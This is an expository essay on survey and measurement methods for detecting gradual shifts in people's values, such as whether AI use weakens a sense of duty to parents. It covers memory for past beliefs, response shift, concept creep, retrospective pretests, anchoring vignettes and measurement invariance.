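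Smith's evidence comes mainly from the General Social Survey, which has asked new samples of American adults many of the same questions since 1972. Where opinion moved steadily in one direction, it typically moved by about 1.1 percentage points a year. With 1,000 people in each sample, chance can easily produce a 4-point difference between two surveys, so a trend at that pace would take about four years to stand out. A trend of 0.2 points a year would take about two decades, although surveys in between would help reveal it sooner.

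### Does seeing the record change the answer?

Showing people their old answer and asking whether they still agree with it can change what they say. Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*, asked students for their beliefs about television violence and later gave them a text arguing against those beliefs. Some then checked their original answer before giving their present one, and their present beliefs were closer to the original than those of students who had not checked.

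In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* (Hessler, Simon and colleagues, 2014), students reported how strongly they believed that watching television violence causes people to commit real violence. Two to twelve weeks later, they read a long text arguing against their belief. An experimenter then read out some of each student's earlier answers, supposedly to confirm that the data belonged to the right person. Students who did not hear their answer about television changed their belief by an average of 2.51 or 2.73 points on a nine-point scale, depending on whether they gave their present or their recalled belief first. Those who heard it changed theirs by an average of 1.72 points, about a third less.

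Hessler and colleagues thought the students might have wanted to appear consistent, especially in front of the person who had just read out their answer. Wolfe and colleagues prefer an explanation like Schwarz's account of unstable survey answers, in which a reminder brings the old view to mind just as people are constructing their present one.

Their second experiment, described in the interim report *Does Misinformation About Past Beliefs Influence Current Beliefs?* (Wolfe, Williams and colleagues, 2020), used false records, much as the choice-blindness experiments did. Students with strong views on whether gun control is effective came back three to ten weeks later and read about 2,200 words for or against it. One group then checked their real earlier answer, another checked an answer that the researchers had reversed, and a third checked only their answers on other topics. Everyone then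 gave their current belief about gun control.

Of the students who saw a reversed answer, 80% accepted it as their own, yet it had no effect on their later beliefs. Neither explanation easily accounts for this, since students who had accepted the false answer should have wanted to appear consistent with it, and it was as prominent as a true one. A true record may also remind people of their earlier reasons, which a false one can't do, but the experiment did not test this.

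It is also unclear whether the true record worked in the second experiment. In the interim report, which covered 325 students, the three groups did not differ significantly in how far their beliefs changed. Hart, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs*, analysed data from 324 students and found that the beliefs of those who had checked a true record changed less than those of the others. The result may therefore depend on the analysis.

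Researchers can avoid most of this problem by asking people for their present view, and what they remember of their old one, before showing them the record. They can't rely on people to find errors in the record. Students accepted 91% of the true answers about gun control and about 80% of the false ones.

If AI systems have gradually moved a person's opinions, reading some old answers might also move them part of the way back. But these experiments measured beliefs only minutes after the reminder, and the students had changed their minds that same day. An old answer may have less influence on someone who has held the new view for years.

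### The same answer under two standards

Even an accurate record can mislead if people now understand the question differently. Suppose a man rates his own tolerance at 4 out of 5 in both 2006 and 2026. In 2006 he would accept people of other religions in six out of ten situations, such as living next door or marrying into his family, and he considers this fairly tolerant. By 2026 he would accept them in eight, but he also expects more of a tolerant person, so he gives himself the same rating.

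| Year | Situations he accepts | Rating by his 2006 standard | Rating by his 2026 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 6 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2026 | 8 of 10 | 5 | 4 |

He has become more tolerant by one point on either standard, but his stored answers don't show it. Both are 4 because his standard has also risen. If he had still accepted only six situations in 2026, he would have rated himself at 3 and appeared to have become less tolerant.

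In 1976 the organisational researchers Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager named three kinds of change. In *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) explain alpha change as a real change on a scale that has stayed the same. Beta change is a recalibration of the scale, as when somebody rates the same behaviour 2 one year and 3 the next. Gamma change is a redefinition of the concept. The man's acceptance of two more situations is an alpha change, and his higher expectations are a beta change. If he had come to think that tolerance means never criticising another person's religion, that would be a gamma change, and his two ratings would no longer measure the same thing.

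Researchers in medicine have studied these problems closely because patients with serious illnesses sometimes report a stable or even improving quality of life. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a person who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After the extreme pain of a kidney stone, they might rate the same back pain at 3. Vanier and colleagues also discuss changes in priorities. Someone left disabled by a car crash may start to judge their quality of life more by their friendships than by their physical ability.

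A doctor comparing a patient's quality of life before and after the crash may treat that change in priorities as a complication, but someone studying values wants to measure it. A method that removes every such shift from the data would also remove the change in values.

The method that Bedeian and colleagues proposed has this weakness. They would ask employees to rate both how things are at work and how they would like them to be. If the ideal ratings change between two surveys, the researchers use that change to convert the earlier ratings to the later scale:

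adjusted earlier rating = *a* + *b* × earlier rating

Here *a* and *b* describe the straight line that best predicts a person's later ideal ratings from their earlier ones. If every ideal has risen by one point, *a* is 1 and *b* is 1. The method then converts an earlier 3 to a 4, so an employee whose rating of how well colleagues share ideas rose from 3 to 4 appears to have seen no improvement. This is reasonable if only the employee's use of the scale has changed. But the employee may now want colleagues to share more ideas than before, and the method assumes that ideals cannot change in this way unless the concept itself changes.

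### Categories that widen

Standards can shift within an hour. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, the researchers made blue dots rarer after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had previously called purple, even when the researchers warned them of the change or paid them to keep their standard the same.

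In another experiment, Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to decide which of 240 proposed studies researchers should be allowed to carry out. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. Students who kept seeing the original mix did not become more likely to reject them.

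This could make a survey miss a real change. If chatbots taught people to write more politely and open insults became rare, people might begin to count a curt reply as rude and report meeting as much rudeness as before. Levari and colleagues similarly suggest that people working to solve a social problem may overlook their own success.

It is uncertain how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, by Albrecht and Spektor, cites later studies that found it in judgements of women's bodies but not men's, so it may depend on what is being judged. Feedback can also reverse it. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of pictures of skin lesions, volunteers who learned whether each answer was right became more reluctant to use a category when it was rare. Without feedback, volunteers used the category slightly more, but the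 difference could have been chance. Moral judgements seldom have a clear right answer, so they are more like the version without feedback, where the effect was weak.

### Should people re-rate their own past?

Some researchers who evaluate training courses deal with shifting standards by asking people, after the course, to rate again how they were before it. The practice owes much to five studies that Howard and colleagues published in 1979, summarised in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007). In the first study, people rated themselves as more dogmatic after an Air Force workshop meant to make them less dogmatic than they had before it. In interviews, they said the workshop had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been at the start.

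Howard's team then ran the workshop again with two groups. One group rated their own dogmatism before and after the workshop, and showed no change. The other gave both ratings at the end, one for the present and one for how they had been before the workshop. In this group, 71% reported becoming less dogmatic.

The second group may have expected the workshop to improve them, as Conway and Ross's students did with the study skills course. Vanier and colleagues accept that such expectations are a rival explanation, which researchers need to rule out.

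Howard's team had some evidence against it. In their third study, they randomly assigned women to training in skills stereotyped as masculine or to a control group, and coded how the women responded aloud to eight recorded situations before and after. Changes in these responses agreed better with the women's self-rated improvement when it was calculated from their re-ratings of the past than from their original ratings. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* also found that re-ratings agreed better with an objective measure of change.

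The fifth study tested re-rating and memory separately. Students on a semester-long course in helping skills re-rated their earlier ability, then tried to recall their original ratings. On average, they recalled the original ratings almost exactly, but their re-ratings differed significantly from them. Many also explained why they now thought their first ratings had been inaccurate. These students knew that their standard had changed, but asking them only about their past answers would not have revealed this.

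Researchers therefore need to say which of these two questions they are asking. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rated his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks he should have rated the earlier pain at 6. These three numbers fit two explanations. If he is right, his pain fell by only 1 point. If he has forgotten how bad it was, it fell by 3 points and his memory has hidden two thirds of the improvement.

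Re-rating is the better method when people have learned to judge something more accurately and still remember how they used to behave. A trainee counsellor who has since watched experts at work may be a good judge of an interview from last term. Re-rating is much less reliable after many years, or when people strongly expect to find that they have changed.

The original answer is better evidence of what a person thought at the time than a later re-rating is. Only the original answer can be used to calculate a hidden share, because the re-rating reflects the person's present view of the past, which is what the researcher wants to test. And if a person's standards have changed along with their values, they re-rate their past by the new standard. Suppose conversations with a chatbot led a woman to see weekly visits to her parents as excessive. She might now describe her earlier self as too devoted,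 and only her original answer would show that the visits had once seemed normal to her.

Researchers can use both original ratings and later re-ratings. According to Nimon and Allen, Howard recommended adding re-ratings to the usual before-and-after design, but some later evaluators used them instead of the original ratings. *Back to the future*, a 2020 review of the method, accepts that standards can shift during a course but notes that they don't always. Evaluators also have a reason to like the method, because people usually rate their past lower in retrospect, as *Retrospective Pretest* notes, and this makes a course look more successful.

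### Has the person changed, or the scale?

Suppose researchers want to know whether using AI systems weakens people's sense of duty to their parents. In 2026 and again in 2036, they ask the same people to rate from 1 to 5 how well they fulfil that duty. The average rating is 4 both times. The researchers could make several checks before concluding that nothing has changed.

Researchers should first make sure that the questionnaire was identical, including the order of the questions. Smith examined the 36 largest short-term changes in the General Social Survey and attributed 10 of them to changes in how the survey was carried out, mostly to changes in the preceding questions. Answers to one item about religious experiences shifted by 14.5 percentage points in a year when it appeared alongside questions about the paranormal. Using an identical questionnaire would stop researchers from mistaking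 such an effect for the influence of AI, but people can still come to interpret the same words differently.

Anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves, can help detect a change in people's standards. Suppose everyone also rates a man who phones his mother every week and visits her once a month. If his average rating rises from 3 in 2026 to 4 in 2036, people have lowered their standard by about a point. Their average self-rating of 4 in 2036 would then be only about 3 by the 2026 standard, a decline that the stable average would have hidden.

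Expecting less of sons and daughters may itself be a change in values, so the researchers should not just correct for the lower standard. The method also assumes that people judge the fictional man as they judge themselves. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that if a vignette describes something outside people's experience, their ratings of it may change for irrelevant reasons. For example, someone whose parents died long ago might rate the man differently after reading a novel about a neglected mother.

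Tests of measurement invariance use several questions about the same attitude, such as visiting parents, paying for their care and asking for their advice. A simple version assumes that each answer depends on the underlying attitude in this way:

answer = *a* + *b* × underlying attitude + random error

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* for each question in both years and test whether either has changed. If *a* has fallen for the question about paying for care, people with the same sense of duty now give it a lower rating. If *b* has risen, the question has become more closely tied to the underlying attitude. *Response shift after coronary revascularization* applied such a test to heart patients before and after treatment. A model that assumed no shift fitted the answers significantly worse, and the researchers traced the difference to two measures. Both shifts were small, with effect sizes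 of about 0.12 and 0.14, below the 0.2 usually considered small.

The test compares questions with each other, so it works only if most of them have kept their meaning. If AI systems had lowered people's standards equally for visits, money and advice, all the answers would move together. The test would not detect this, and the movement would look like a real change in the underlying attitude. If the lower standards had cancelled out a real decline, the attitude would appear not to have changed.

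Questions about behaviour leave less room for interpretation. Researchers could ask people how often they saw their parents last month, or use phone records with their consent. A change in how people interpret the numbers would be unlikely to explain a fall from four visits to two. But people may visit less because they have moved away, without caring any less. They also need to report their behaviour at the time, because even memories of how often people brushed their teeth have proved biased towards their present attitudes, as Hessler and colleagues note.

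### Cause and judgement

Even if all these checks pointed to a real decline, the researchers would not know its cause. For example, people might use AI heavily in a job whose long hours also leave them less time to see their parents. Recording AI use alongside attitudes could show which changed first, but not whether something else caused both changes.

If researchers could randomly assign people to use or avoid AI systems, they could attribute any lasting difference larger than chance to AI. But the comparison would miss any changes that users passed on to the people around them, and it would not show whether users' values had changed or only how they interpreted the questions. In Howard's third study, standards shifted among the women who had the training but not among the controls, so both groups in an AI study would also need to rate vignettes and report their behaviour.

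Researchers can no longer get a clean baseline from people who already use AI every day, because answers recorded in 2026 may include changes that have already happened. This makes older surveys valuable. If a panel was asked about family duties in 2015, before today's chatbots existed, researchers can ask the same people the same questions now.

None of these records can settle whether a change was good. A woman's answers might show that she went from weekly visits to monthly ones, and a randomised study might show that talking to chatbots tends to have this effect. She and her brother could accept both findings, yet he might call the change neglect while she thinks she used to give up too much of her own life.
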